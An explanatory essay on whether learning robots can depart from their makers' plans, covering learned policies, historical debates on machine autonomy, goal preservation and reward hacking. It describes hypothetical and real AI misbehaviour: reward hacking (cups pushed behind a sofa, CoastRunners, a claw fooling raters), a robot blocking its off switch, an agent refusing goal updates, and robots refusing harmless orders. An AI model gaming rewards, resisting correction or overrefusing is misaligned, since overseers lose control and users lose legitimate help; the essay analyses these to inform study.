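# Can a Learning Robot Go Against Its Original Plan? Autonomy, Unexpected Behaviour and the Fear of Losing Control

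## How a robot gets its plan, and how learning changes that

A robot is a machine that senses its surroundings and moves its own body in response. For most of the history of robotics, people worked out a robot's movements beforehand and programmed them. A growing number of robots now use behaviour that a neural network has learned from examples or practice. Researchers use the term embodied AI for an AI system that senses and acts in the physical world through a body, such as a robot arm, a humanoid or a driverless car. Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI*, describe it as the overlap between classical robots and AI agents, most of which have no body. They also admit that the term is partly marketing.

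People who worry about robots often ask whether one could go against its original plan. The question assumes that the robot has a plan, stored in one place where somebody could look it up. For an ordinary factory arm, that is roughly true.

### The programmed arm

Factories had a record 5 million industrial robots in operation in 2025, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. Workers instruct most robot systems with a teach pendant, a portable control device, according to the technical manual of OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator. In this decades-old technique, which OSHA (1987) called teach-and-repeat, a trained operator keys in steps such as up-down, left-right and in-out while the arm moves slowly, and the arm then repeats them.

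The result is a list of instructions: move to this point, close the gripper, lift, swing over there, open the gripper. Anyone who has the program can work out where the gripper will be four seconds from now. Barez (2026) points out in *AI robots can go rogue* that industrial safety standards developed around this predictability, because if engineers can map an arm's path, they can put a cage or a laser tripwire around it.

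Even a robot that follows a fixed program can surprise people. OSHA warns that its movement is predictable only while the workpiece and the surroundings stay the same, and that a complex program may include movements so infrequent that nobody nearby expects them. These rare movements are still written into the program, though, so someone who read it patiently could have found them.

Programmed robots can already use feedback from sensors. *Physical AI* (Physical Intelligence Team, Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) treats the difference between older and newer robots as a matter of degree. At one end of its scale, an industrial arm follows a fixed procedure and re-grasps a part that has shifted. At the other end, a robot has to infer what somebody wants from an instruction or a demonstration.

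### The learned policy

Take a home robot with one arm and a camera, which a company has trained to clear cups from a table. No program inside it lists the points that the gripper should pass through, because every kitchen table is different. What it has is a policy: the learned rule that turns what the robot senses into its next movement. A policy is a function in the mathematical sense, with observations going in and actions coming out. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, write it like this:

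π(Aₜ | oₜ), where oₜ = [Iₜ, ℓₜ, qₜ]

The observation oₜ at time t consists of the camera images Iₜ, the instruction in words ℓₜ, and the state qₜ of the robot's body, such as its joint angles. The action chunk Aₜ is a short series of movements that the robot carries out before the policy computes the next chunk. The vertical bar means "given". The policy π assigns probabilities to actions, so the robot can reach slightly differently on different tries, even when the table in front of it looks the same.

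In a modern robot the function is a neural network, and it is determined by the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Most of the recent models that Kadam and Parsa surveyed have between 3 and 7 billion weights. An engineer could print out every weight in the cup robot and still not know how the arm will respond to a blue mug near the edge of the table, so the practical way to find out is to test it.

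One way to set the weights is reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error. The robot (or a simulated copy of it) acts, and software scores the result with a single number, the reward. Training then shifts the weights so that actions which brought more reward than expected become more likely, and the cycle repeats many times. For the cup robot, the reward might be one point for each cup that leaves the table. The reward is based on results and leaves the method open, which is both the appeal of reinforcement learning and the source of much of its trouble. Practice on a real robot is slow because collecting one minute of data takes one minute, as the robotics researcher Brendan Tidd told Radcliffe and Green (2026) of the Australian science agency CSIRO. But it can work well. Kadam and Parsa describe a method called RECAP, which combines a robot's own attempts with demonstrations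 and expert corrections. Its developers used it to train robots to fold laundry, assemble boxes and make espresso. In the most difficult jobs, the robots got through over twice as much work in the same time and failed about half as often.

Imitation learning needs no reward. A person steers the arm through the job by remote control while a computer records the camera images and the movements. Training then adjusts the weights until the network reproduces the recorded movements when it receives the recorded images. ACT, a method from 2023, learned fine two-handed skills from 50 demonstrations per task. General-purpose models use far more data, about 10,000 hours in the case of π0, a model from the company Physical Intelligence. Training scores the network on how closely its movements match the recording. In the simplest version, a one-centimetre error counts the same in empty air as at the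 rim of a full cup, where it could spill the tea.

A vision-language-action model is a neural network that takes camera images and a verbal instruction and outputs robot movements. Developers start with a model already trained on pictures and text from the web, then train it further on robot data, usually by imitation and sometimes also with reinforcement learning. RT-2, which introduced the term in 2023, represented robot actions as text so that a network built to produce sentences could produce movements. The web data gives the robot general knowledge that its demonstrations may lack. The cup robot's demonstrators may never have shown it a tin camping mug, but the web has many pictures of them. A newer approach returns to controlling the robot with a program, but the model writes it instead of a person. Kadam and Parsa mention two Google models from late 2026, Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini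 4 Hydrogen, which plan the task and then write and run code to control robot arms, rather than outputting movements directly.

No training method can cover every kitchen a robot might work in. The difference between the situations a robot was trained on and those it meets in use is called distribution shift, and training in simulation makes it worse. *Position: Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026) lists some of the reasons: friction and mass are hard to model exactly, real robots wear out, and rendered images differ from what a real camera captures.

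Small changes to a scene can sharply reduce a learning robot's success. OpenVLA and π0, two well-known models from 2024, succeed more than 90% of the time on a set of simulated tasks called LIBERO. Kadam and Parsa report that both fell to 0% when the objects were moved slightly from their training positions. A successor from 2025, π0.5, held up better and kept 38% on one group of tasks. In another test, a new camera viewpoint or a new starting pose for the arm cut success from about 95% to under 30%. A good part of these models' high scores apparently came from memorising where the objects were during training.

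### Five layers of the plan

The factory arm's program could be called its plan, but the cup robot's plan could be any of at least five things.

| Layer | In the cup robot | A possible gap |
|---|---|---|
| Intended behaviour: what the designers want | Used cups end up on a tray, unbroken, and nobody gets bumped | Nobody at the company thought about the cup that holds the family's pencils |
| Specification: what they write down or supply for training | A few hundred demonstrations, and a rule that gives one point for each cup cleared | The rule makes no exception for a cup that is still half full |
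| Training signal: what actually earns reward during training | A camera program counts the cups it can see on the table, and pays a point whenever the count drops | A cup behind the cereal box counts as cleared |
| Learned policy: what the weights make the robot do | The arm reaches for white, round objects, because every cup in training was white | The sugar bowl goes on the tray and the blue mug stays |
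| Request: what the user asks for now | "Clear the table, but leave my tea" | No instruction in training contained an exception, so the tea goes too |

These layers have different makers and take different forms, and nothing forces them to match. The intention is in people's heads and perhaps in meeting notes. The specification is a set of files. The training signal is a number that software computes repeatedly, and the policy is a few billion weights. The request is a sentence somebody speaks, possibly years after the designers moved on to another product.

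Any two layers can disagree, not just neighbouring ones, and sometimes a lower layer matches the intention better than the one above it. Suppose the people who recorded the demonstrations always left half-full cups standing out of good manners, and the policy learned to do the same. The robot then breaks the written rule but does what the designers wanted. Or suppose a user tells the robot to throw a cup at the cat. The robot must go against either the user or its designers, and better training can't remove that conflict because it is between people.

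Some gaps between what a user wants and what a robot has learned are less dramatic. A user may ask for the cups to be put in the sink when every demonstration ended at the tray. A policy can also be wrong even when the reward signal is sound. In a training kitchen with only white cups, a policy that grabs white things earns every available point, so it scores the same as one that grabs cups. If the robot then competently pursues the wrong goal in a new setting, researchers call the failure goal misgeneralization. Earning points by pushing cups behind the cereal box would instead be reward hacking.

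The cup robot is invented, but researchers have seen such gaps in real systems. Kadam and Parsa report a gap between the request and the policy in the LIBERO tests, where many of the models largely ignored the instruction. Behdin and colleagues note that putting a robot to work can reveal mismatches between the task engineers specified in simulation and what people want in the real world. They add that what people want changes, as regulations and priorities do, while the old specification stays the same. Perlo and colleagues list misspecified goals and misaligned behaviour among the causes of accidental harm, along with hardware malfunctions and a failure to understand what things mean. As an example of such a failure, they describe a humanoid that puts a full glass of milk on a tilted table.

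Hardware trouble can spoil the result even when all five layers agree. *RoboAda* (2026) describes robots whose bodies have changed in ways that a camera cannot show, so the policy outputs the same commands as before but the arm moves differently. The planned movement is usually still sensible. If the cup robot drops a mug because a joint has worn loose, looking for the cause in its training will not help.

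### Robots that have learned

Most learning robots do not keep changing from day to day once they are deployed. Engineers train the policy, freeze the weights, and ship the robot, then retrain it when performance gets bad enough. Behdin and colleagues call this "train-then-fix". They think it is a mistake and want deployed systems to keep learning, so their account of it as the normal practice is fairly credible. *Dejavu* (2025), a paper on letting robots reuse past experience, notes that the main network in vision-language-action models is also typically frozen after deployment, because the computers on real robots cannot handle frequent large-scale retraining.

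A cup robot that drops a mug on Monday has the same weights on Tuesday, so it will probably reach for the same mug in much the same way. It may not even have a record of Monday. Kadam and Parsa write that most vision-language-action models take in only the present moment, and that most of those with a memory retain only minutes. The company may well collect recordings from its customers' kitchens, train a new version and send it out, but in that case people have changed the robot, and someone can look up when they did.

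In most cases, then, a "learning robot" is one that has already learned. Some robots are exceptions, such as those in Walden Robotics' factories, which keep learning on the job according to *Data centers to factory floors* (Stevens, 2026). Even with frozen weights, a robot can make a movement that nobody has seen it make before, because a new scene gives the function a new input.

### Where learned policies are at work

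Learned policies now run on nearly every kind of robot, including single arms, two-armed machines, four-legged robots, drones, wheeled robots, cars and humanoids, though many of these are still research machines. A humanoid often has two layers of learned control, with a vision-language-action model choosing what to do and a separate network, trained by reinforcement learning, keeping the robot upright.

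Commercial use is furthest along in narrow jobs. Constantin's *Nomagic puts an AI brain into live warehouse robots* (2026) reports that Nomagic, a warehouse robotics company, runs a vision-language-action model in live warehouses and says the model halved the number of times a person had to step in because of the robot. The logistics firm GXO and the robot maker Apptronik aim to put up to 1,000 humanoid robots in warehouses over four years if trials succeed, according to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026).

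Homes are harder. The California company Figure tested its humanoids on tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds in 30 homes that were new to them, and counted a trial as a success only if the robot finished the whole task. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that the robots succeeded in 56% of trials, compared with 9% for a version trained without Figure's dataset of human behaviour. *MolmoAct2*, a May 2026 paper on an open model for robot arms, judges that success rates across the field were too low for dependable use, even after extra training for a particular task.

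## What "going against the plan" and "autonomy" mean

An old argument concludes that no machine can ever go against its makers' plan. It runs like this:

1. A machine does only what its program determines.
2. The makers wrote the program.
3. The makers intend whatever their program determines.
4. So the machine does only what its makers intend.

The argument is valid, so anyone who disagrees with the conclusion has to reject a premise. In practice, people rarely state the premises. They just say that computers only do what we tell them to.

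### Lovelace's sentence

The most famous version comes from the English mathematician Ada Lovelace, who in the 1840s published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. She wrote that the engine "has no pretensions to originate anything" and "can do whatever we know how to order it to perform". The physicist Douglas Hartree revived her words a century later. According to *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment* (2024), Hartree had objected to the phrase "electronic brain" since 1946, when he told The Times that the new machines could "only do precisely what they are instructed to do". He quoted Lovelace in a 1949 book to strengthen the point.

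Lovelace's sentence is more careful than the argument people have built on it. She was describing what people could get the engine to do, and she knew they often wouldn't know the answer beforehand. Elsewhere in the same notes, she pointed out that the engine could solve a formula nobody had already solved, as long as the operator knew the steps.

Turing (1950), the British mathematician who helped found computer science, replied that machines often surprised him. He would assume that two points in a circuit had the same voltage, forget the assumption, and then get a result he did not expect. He foresaw that critics would credit the surprise to him rather than the machine. But he argued that people who raise the objection wrongly assume that whoever knows a fact immediately knows everything that follows from it. A programmer can know every line of a program without having worked out what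 it will do with an input nobody has tried.

A program can determine behaviour that its makers did not intend, even if it does not learn. Turing had a small program on the Manchester computer that answered any sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to study the answers and then predict the reply to a new number. People could not predict the replies, although the program determined every one.

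In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) described an owner who programs a bottle factory for maximum productivity. The factory may bankrupt him with bottles he cannot sell before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The owner arguably got the maximum productivity he intended, but he wanted many bottles in order to sell them, and the program covered only making them.

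An essay in The American Scholar still defends the old view that a computer does only what people know how to order it to do, through elementary operations on bits. This is true of the bits, but knowing them all helps us predict the computer's behaviour no more than a printout of the cup robot's weights helps us predict what that robot will do.

### Who writes a learned program?

Learning challenges a different premise, that the makers wrote the program. Turing thought machines that could not learn were a poor route to intelligence. *Passed the Turing Test* (2024) reproduces a passage in which he predicted that a machine with everything built in would reveal that it was a machine by repeating the same sort of mistake. He proposed building a simple "child machine" and educating it. One method used signals for reward and punishment, which is recognisably the idea behind reinforcement learning.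 Turing had taught one such machine a few things, but he considered his methods too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success.

Turing noticed two consequences that matter for robots. If the teacher can communicate only through rewards and punishments, the pupil can receive no more information than their total number allows, so much of what the teacher wants never gets across. The teacher also "will often be very largely ignorant" of what happens inside the pupil, even if he can predict some of its behaviour. Turing thought this made the slogan that machines do only what we know how to order look strange.

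Turing explained how a learning machine's rules can change even though they are supposed to describe everything it will ever do. He said it has two sorts of rules. The permanent ones govern how it learns, while the ones that learning changes have "only an ephemeral validity". He compared this to the Constitution of the United States, presumably because it stays largely fixed while the laws made under it change. In the cup robot, the training code is permanent and learning changes the weights. Engineers wrote the code and chose the demonstrations and the reward, but nobody wrote the billions of weights that training produced.

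By 1960, Arthur Samuel of IBM had built a program that played checkers and improved with experience. According to American Scientist's *The Manifest Destiny of Artificial Intelligence*, it played against various opponents, including itself, learned from its wins and losses, and began to beat Samuel quite early on. The tribute *Arthur Samuel* adds that he used the many published volumes of annotated games, in which experts had marked the good and bad moves.

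Wiener explained the general method. A simple game-playing machine gives each possible move a score, something like this:

score = w₁ × (pieces gained) + w₂ × (command of the pieces) + w₃ × (mobility) + …

The machine then plays the move with the highest score. In the most rigid machines, a person fixes the numbers w₁, w₂, w₃ and so on. Between games, a learning machine uses the record of past play to calculate which numbers would have fitted the won games better than the lost ones. The programmer still chooses which factors the machine may take into account, but how much each one counts depends on the results of past games.

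Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of play, such machines could clearly outplay the person who had programmed them. He concluded that they "escape from the completely effective control" of their maker. He rejected outright the popular belief that a machine can produce only what someone put into it, because he thought the belief made people complacent.

Samuel, who worked in the field himself, published a refutation in *Science* four months later. In the abridged version in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he insisted that a machine "is not a genie", that it has no will, and that "nothing comes out which has not been put in", apart from the occasional malfunction. He argued that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's own or "subsidiary intentions derived from these" by rules the programmer specified.

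This is almost the whole of the old argument, and few people were better placed than Samuel to know what a learning program does. He was right about an important part of it. His program found moves he would not have found, but they were always moves in a game of checkers, and it always played to win, which was the goal he had given it.

A step can be "derived" from my instructions by rules I wrote and still be one I would have forbidden if asked. The bottle factory's millionth bottle follows from the owner's instructions in this way. Samuel's reply also fits the cup robot less well than it fitted his checkers program, because he had specified what his program took into account, and the makers of a modern neural network usually don't specify this.

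Wiener's concerns did not depend on machines having a will. His examples were stories about magic that grants wishes literally. In W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death in a factory. Wiener also worried about speed. People may be able in principle to understand any machine they build, but they may do so only long after it has finished the job. An off switch is little use to someone who doesn't know when to press it. Wiener compared this to a patient whose muscles work but who falls over because he cannot feel the position of his legs.

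Samuel still disagreed with Wiener two decades later. In comments sent to a colleague, Samuel (1981) accused him of an "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation and of blaming the computer for human failings. He preferred Wiener's 1952 view that the danger lay in "our own stupidities and shortcomings" and not in any independent will, and he called that conclusion still valid. But it is quite close to Wiener's 1960 warning, since a badly chosen purpose is also a human shortcoming. The two men disagreed mostly about how worried to be. A robot can still do damage when the only fault is in the instructions people gave it.

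### Four meanings of "against"

Part of the confusion comes from the word "against", which people use for at least four different things.

- A fault: some part of the robot does not work as it should. The cup robot's camera image freezes, and the arm keeps reaching for a cup that somebody took away a minute ago.
- Literal obedience to a bad specification: the robot does what its makers wrote down, and they wrote down the wrong thing. The company requires an empty table by eight every morning. At 7:59 the robot removes a coffee that its owner has just poured.
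- Competent pursuit of another goal: this is goal misgeneralization. In the training kitchen every used cup stood on a coaster. In a new home the robot lifts a small cactus off its coaster, carries it to the tray without spilling any soil, and leaves the cups.
- Resistance to correction: the robot acts so as to stop people from changing or halting what it does. Someone reaches for the off switch, and the robot moves its arm in the way because a robot that is off clears no cups.

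Samuel could set malfunctions aside because only a malfunction contradicts the premise that a machine does what its program determines. The robot that takes the fresh coffee follows its makers' rule exactly. Reward hacking is the same kind of case, since the hacked reward is still the one the makers wrote. In the cactus case, the makers' rule was fine, but the learned policy departed from it.

The borders are somewhat blurred. If a programmer types 30 where she meant 3, people would call that a fault, although the robot is obeying her literally. A robot that fumbles in an unfamiliar kitchen also fits best with the faults because it isn't pursuing another goal, even though nothing in it is broken. The cactus case is different because the robot is good at what it is doing.

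A robot's behaviour counts as resistance only if it responds to an attempted correction in a way that makes the correction less likely to succeed. It doesn't have to involve anger or any other feeling. People can easily see resistance where there is none. For example, a robot that keeps working after someone shouts "stop" may have a bad microphone.

It also matters more than the rest for a practical reason. Engineers can replace a camera, rewrite a rule about eight o'clock or record new demonstrations without coasters. All of these repairs assume that the robot lets them. (Whether real systems have resisted being switched off is a matter for the section on loss of control.)

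### Two meanings of autonomy

"Autonomous" causes similar trouble. In robotics, an autonomous machine acts without moment-to-moment human direction. The philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig (2020), in *Fully Autonomous AI*, points out that this usage assumes the machine has a fixed purpose. A self-driving car, for example, has to travel safely and efficiently from one place to another, and is called autonomous only because it can work out how to do this by itself in traffic.

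Philosophers usually mean something much stronger by "autonomy". The Greek roots of the word mean "self" and "law", and for Immanuel Kant autonomy was the capacity to give oneself the law. An agent that is autonomous in this sense chooses its own goals or principles. It might devote itself to knowledge or to justice.

The cup robot is autonomous in the engineer's sense because nobody steers it and its policy determines which cup the arm picks up first. It cannot consider whether clearing tables is worth doing. A robot with more of this kind of autonomy could run for a month without help or handle a dinner party, but it would be no closer to choosing its own purpose.

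Michael Wheeler observes in *Autonomy* that unease about autonomous AI is most vivid in the idea of a superintelligence that generates its own goals, far from ours. So people fear autonomy in the philosopher's sense, but companies use the same word to sell products that are autonomous in the engineer's sense.

Some philosophers think that even the stronger kind is less alarming than it sounds. In *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, Hooker and Kim (2019) object to the common picture of an autonomous agent as one that sets its own agenda free of all constraints. They draw on duty-based ethics, which treats ethics as an internal constraint on an autonomous agent. On this view, a machine that ignored all constraints and turned against people would not be truly autonomous. That may well be the right way to use the word, but it offers little protection, because a machine that is not truly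 autonomous can still injure people.

None of the four kinds of going against the plan requires a robot to govern itself. Even the robot that blocks its off switch needs only a goal and some representation that being off would interfere with that goal.

### Could a machine change its own goals?

A machine could go against its plan in a fifth and more radical way if it could choose new final goals, the things it pursues for their own sake. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom think that a rational machine would instead protect the goals it has.

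Totschnig calls their reasoning the finality argument. A rational agent judges every possible action by its current final goal, including the action of changing that goal. If the agent changed its goal, it would stop working towards the original one, making that goal less likely to be achieved, so it will not make the change.

A far more capable cup robot might plan ahead with the sole goal of clearing as many cups as possible. If it clears 20 cups a day and its owner offers an update that would make it water the plants instead, accepting would reduce the number of cups it clears over the next hundred days from 2,000 to zero. The robot might know that it would pursue the new goal just as strongly after the update, but this would not count in favour of accepting, because it judges the update by its current goal of clearing cups.

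Bostrom counts keeping one's goal among several things that would help with almost any goal. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad quotes his definition, which covers "a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", and disputes how others have used it to argue that AI would seek power. The finality argument gives reason for both fear and hope. An AI with the goal of making paper clips might turn the whole universe into paper clips without ever reconsidering its goal. But if people managed to give an AI the goal of serving humanity, it would keep that goal too.

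Totschnig admits that some easy objections fail. One is that humans change their life goals, so machines could too. The other side answers that human minds evolved haphazardly and perhaps never had a single final goal. Another objection is that pursuing paper clips to the end of the universe is stupid. It looks stupid to humans, but that may be a fact about humans more than about intelligence.

His own objection is that a goal can't be separated from an agent's beliefs about the world, because the agent interprets the goal through those beliefs, and they change as it learns. An agent making paper clips, for example, would have to work out whether a bent piece of wire still counts as one after it has used up all the paper and all the people who might have clipped it. More exact wording doesn't solve this. The definition of a metre mentions light, a vacuum and a second, and each of those concepts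 rests on scientific theories that could turn out to be confused. Someone ordered today to collect phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought escaped from burning things, would have to decide what the order could mean.

This seems right, and it weakens the hopeful side of the finality argument more than the frightening side. An AI could keep the words "serve humanity" as its goal forever and still do something its makers would hate.

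Totschnig further argues that an AI with a general understanding of the world would also understand what goals are, including that a goal has force only because of some value behind it. It would therefore adopt a goal only if it found the goal valid. He considers this incontrovertible, which is a bit strong. People can understand why others regard a rule as binding without being moved by it themselves. An AI might likewise know everything about how goals are justified and still keep making paper clips.

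In *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, the computer scientist Louise Dennis (2020) raises a more practical objection to the finality argument, which assumes an agent that can predict the results of its actions perfectly. No such agent can exist, because a perfect model of reality would have to be as complex as reality. So an agent that never chose an action it expected to change its goal could still change its goal by accident. Real systems also take shortcuts, such as choosing a good-enough action when there is no time to find the best one. But Dennis doubts that a fixed goal rules out full autonomy. A machine with the permanent goal of benefiting humanity could start making paper clips, notice that the world had enough of them, and move on to something else. Most people who watched it would call it autonomous.

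Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* that giving up a goal is not in itself irrational. Being rational about means requires an agent to pursue the goals it has. The agent can do everything a goal requires until it drops that goal, and afterwards it has no reason to pursue it because the goal is no longer its own. It can therefore give up a goal without ever failing to pursue one it had at the time.

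A critic in the online discussion of the paper responded with a case adapted from one of the paper's examples. Marian, a painter, wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days. She knows she will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a button on the first day. The critic argued that if she doesn't press it, she is irrational at that moment, because she still wants a blue wall and is giving up a necessary means to it.

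The critic has the better of this, if Marian cares today about how the wall looks tomorrow. Whether an artificial agent would care in that way depends on how it scores the future. Participants in the same discussion wrote down two possibilities:

E[Σₜ V₀(sₜ)]  or  E[Σₜ Vₜ(sₜ)]

Here sₜ is the state of the world at time t, V₀ is its value according to the agent's current goal, Vₜ is its value according to whatever goal the agent will have at time t, and E is the expected value. An agent that maximises the expression on the left refuses the plant update, as Omohundro and Bostrom predict. An agent that maximises the one on the right will readily change its goal, but it would favour a trivially easy one, such as standing still, which would leave the table dirty. One participant believed that attempts to describe an agent that is indifferent to changes in its goal had so far failed.

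Rhys Southan conceded in the discussion that developers might well build AIs that protect their goals. He claimed only that rationality by itself does not require AIs to do so. The finality argument is therefore a reasonable prediction about one kind of agent, but it does not hold for all agents.

Bostrom and his allies warn against picturing AI as a human. Totschnig replies that they mistakenly picture it as one of today's computer programs, which carries out its task blindly. Pär Segerdahl (2022), a Swedish research ethicist, wonders whether it is meaningful to look for the right human self-image to project onto future AI.

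The dispute mostly doesn't apply to robots that exist now. Totschnig himself says that a self-driving car cannot revise its purpose, because it can learn nothing outside road traffic. The ordinary cup robot is even further from being able to do so, and it gets a new goal only when people give it one. If it learned by imitation, it may contain no explicit score for cups that it could protect or rewrite, and its weights are frozen anyway.

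### Robots built to refuse

Designers may want a machine to refuse some orders long before it can choose its own goals. A cup robot that obeyed every instruction would put the tin camping mug in the microwave if a child told it to. In 1960, Wiener compared intelligent machines to slaves, whose owners wanted them to be both clever and obedient, and wrote that "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together".

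Gordon Briggs and Matthias Scheutz, roboticists at Tufts University, worked on this problem in a 2015 paper on how robots can appropriately reject directives. Before acting on an order, the robot checks whether it knows how to carry it out, whether it is physically able to, whether it can do so right now, whether its social role obliges it to do what this person asks, and whether the action would break any rule. If a check fails, the robot declines and gives the reason.

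In their best-known demonstration, a small humanoid stands on a table and a person tells it to walk forward, over the edge. It declines because there is nothing ahead to support it. The person then promises to catch it, and it walks. The refusal depends on what the robot knows about its situation, so new information can reverse it. This is very different from a robot that fights to keep a goal. It also means that someone could get the robot to walk off the table by falsely promising to catch it.

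The computer scientist Reuth Mirsky takes the idea of "intelligent disobedience" from guide dogs. A guide dog learns to follow its handler's commands, but also to ignore the command to go forward when a car is coming. This refusal is an essential part of the dog's training rather than a rebellion against it, and it serves the handler, who wants to stay alive even more than to cross the road. Mirsky argues that artificial teammates should sometimes be able to disobey in the same way.

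Some designs put the refusal in a separate part of the machine. Dennis describes an "ethical governor" that Ronald Arkin and colleagues proposed for autonomous weapons. It checks the weapon's targeting decisions against a symbolic version of the laws of war and the rules of engagement, and can veto those decisions. A later system by Paul Bremner and colleagues can also make the robot's planner consider options it had left out. The machine doesn't acquire a new goal in either case, because its builders decided beforehand which actions to rule out.

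So a robot can carry out the plan by refusing an order. When the robot leaves the mug out of the microwave, it does what its designers intended, and the child's parents will probably agree with the designers once they hear about it. Of the five layers of the plan, the robot goes against only the user's request.

A robot designed to refuse some orders can refuse the wrong ones, so refusal is one more behaviour that can diverge from what people wanted. If the robot's camera misidentifies a ceramic mug as metal, the robot will refuse a harmless order. This is an ordinary fault, even though the refusal mechanism worked correctly. If every dangerous object in training was red, the robot may permanently refuse to touch red cups.

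It also matters a lot what the robot refuses to do. If it refuses to start something, people can usually do it themselves or overrule the robot after checking, but if it refuses to stop, they lose that freedom. A guide dog disobeys by standing still, and the handler can always drop the harness. Standing still isn't safe everywhere, though. A driverless car that stops on a railway crossing out of caution and refuses to move puts its passengers in danger. A robot that can refuse therefore needs someone who can override it, and its designers have to decide who that is before the robot faces conflicting instructions from, for example, a parent and a child.

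Even then, a planned refusal is only as good as the plan. The cup robot's maker could build it to refuse to load dishwashers made by a rival company. The robot would be doing what its maker intended, but its owner could reasonably complain that it had turned against her.

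## Earning the reward without doing the task

A maker with good intentions can also end up with a robot that nobody wants. Reinforcement learning needs a number to increase, and "the living room is tidy" is not a number. The failure that follows takes three steps:

1. The designers want something, such as used cups in the kitchen.
2. They reward something measurable that usually goes along with it, which researchers call a proxy.
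3. Training tries many behaviours and strengthens those that score well, including any that score well without giving the designers what they wanted.

The result is reward hacking. The name suggests cunning, but the process needs none.

### Five cups and a sofa

Suppose the cup robot now has wheels and has to clear five cups from a living room. The designers pay 1 point for each cup that is out of the camera's sight, and subtract 0.01 points per second so that the robot doesn't dawdle:

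reward = (cups out of sight) − 0.01 × (seconds taken)

| What the robot does | Time | Reward | Cups put away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carries the cups to the kitchen | 100 seconds | 5 − 1.00 = 4.0 | 5 |
| Pushes the cups behind the sofa | 20 seconds | 5 − 0.20 = 4.8 | 0 |

If training comes across both behaviours, it will favour the sofa. The camera works and the code contains no mistake.

Removing the time penalty would make both behaviours earn exactly 5, so the robot would still have no reason to prefer the kitchen. The designers could instead give an extra 0.2 points whenever a cup arrives in the kitchen. Carrying would then earn 5.0, more than the sofa behaviour. But the robot could also collect the bonus repeatedly by wheeling one cup back and forth through the kitchen door. If a round trip takes five seconds, it would gain a net 0.15 points each time, until the battery runs out.

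*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 surprising incidents from AI research, describes a very similar case from 2016 in a boat-racing game called CoastRunners. Researchers rewarded a learning program with the game's score, which also counts targets hit along the way. The program found a lagoon where it could circle forever, hitting three targets each time they reappeared. It never finished the race, but on average it scored 20 percent more than human players.

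### When is a reward hackable?

The first formal definition came from Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. A proxy is hackable if some change of policy raises the proxy return while lowering the true return. In symbols, there are two policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

J₁(π) is the expected total reward for policy π under the proxy, with later rewards usually counting for a little less. J₂(π) is the same total under the true reward, which captures what the designers want. If π carries the cups and π′ pushes them behind the sofa, the proxy total rises from J₁(π) = 4.0 to J₁(π′) = 4.8, while the number of cups put away falls from 5 to 0.

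Leaving something out of a reward does not always make it hackable. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. If the owner rewards only the attic and the bedroom, a worse result never scores higher than a better one. If the owner rewards only the attic, cleaning just the attic scores 1 and cleaning just the bedroom and kitchen scores 0, even though the owner values the two rooms twice as much.

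Ignoring differences in importance can also be harmless or harmful, depending on how much each room is worth. Suppose the attic and bedroom are really worth 1 and 1.5, the kitchen is worth 2, and the robot gets 1 point for each room. This proxy is safe. But if the kitchen is worth 3, the robot will prefer cleaning the attic and bedroom, worth 2.5 together, to cleaning the kitchen alone. It is hard to tell whether a reward is safe by looking at it.

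The rooms example has only eight possible policies, since the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. For robots that can also choose at random, with any probabilities, the result is much worse. The return is then a weighted sum:

J(π) = Σ R(s, a) × F(s, a)

Here F(s, a) is how often the policy takes action a in situation s, and R(s, a) is the reward for it. The proxy and the true reward put different weights on the same frequencies. Skalse and colleagues proved that some change in the frequencies will then raise one sum and lower the other, unless the two rewards rank all policies in the same order or one of them is constant. The robot can't learn anything from a constant reward, so that case is safe.

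This result shows only that a bad change of policy exists, not that reinforcement learning is hopeless. Training may never come close to making that change, and Skalse and colleagues call their definition conservative. If nearly every useful reward is hackable, the label doesn't help an engineer decide which rewards to worry about.

Later definitions are meant to be more selective. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) counts a training step as hacking if it raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. Oddly, this means that a robot that puts away no cups at the start of training and then learns to go straight to the sofa has not hacked anything, because it is putting away no fewer cups than before. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) argues that a definition should set a threshold for the true reward, below which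 hacking has occurred, and should exclude rewards that were never reasonable proxies. This counts the sofa robot as hacking and is probably closer to what most people mean by the term.

### A claw, a humanoid and a radio

The best-known examples involving robots or hardware are not new. Dharna and colleagues retell three of them, from 2017, 2024 and 2002.

In the 2017 experiment, a claw was supposed to grasp objects, and people supplied the reward by watching pairs of short video clips and choosing the one that looked closer to success. They saw the scene from a single angle, so the claw could earn the reward by moving between the camera and the object, which made it look as if it was holding the object. The researchers fixed this by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

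The 2024 experiment used a simulated humanoid. Simulations of this kind normally end a trial when the robot's torso drops too low, but the researchers removed that rule. They also rewarded the robot for finding new ways of moving instead of for walking well, and sorted the results by how much of the time each foot touched the ground. They had assumed that the robot could not move without either foot ever touching the ground. The humanoid fell over and learned to glide along on its hips, with its torso and hands in the air. Dharna and colleagues report no fix, though restoring the old rule would presumably have been enough.

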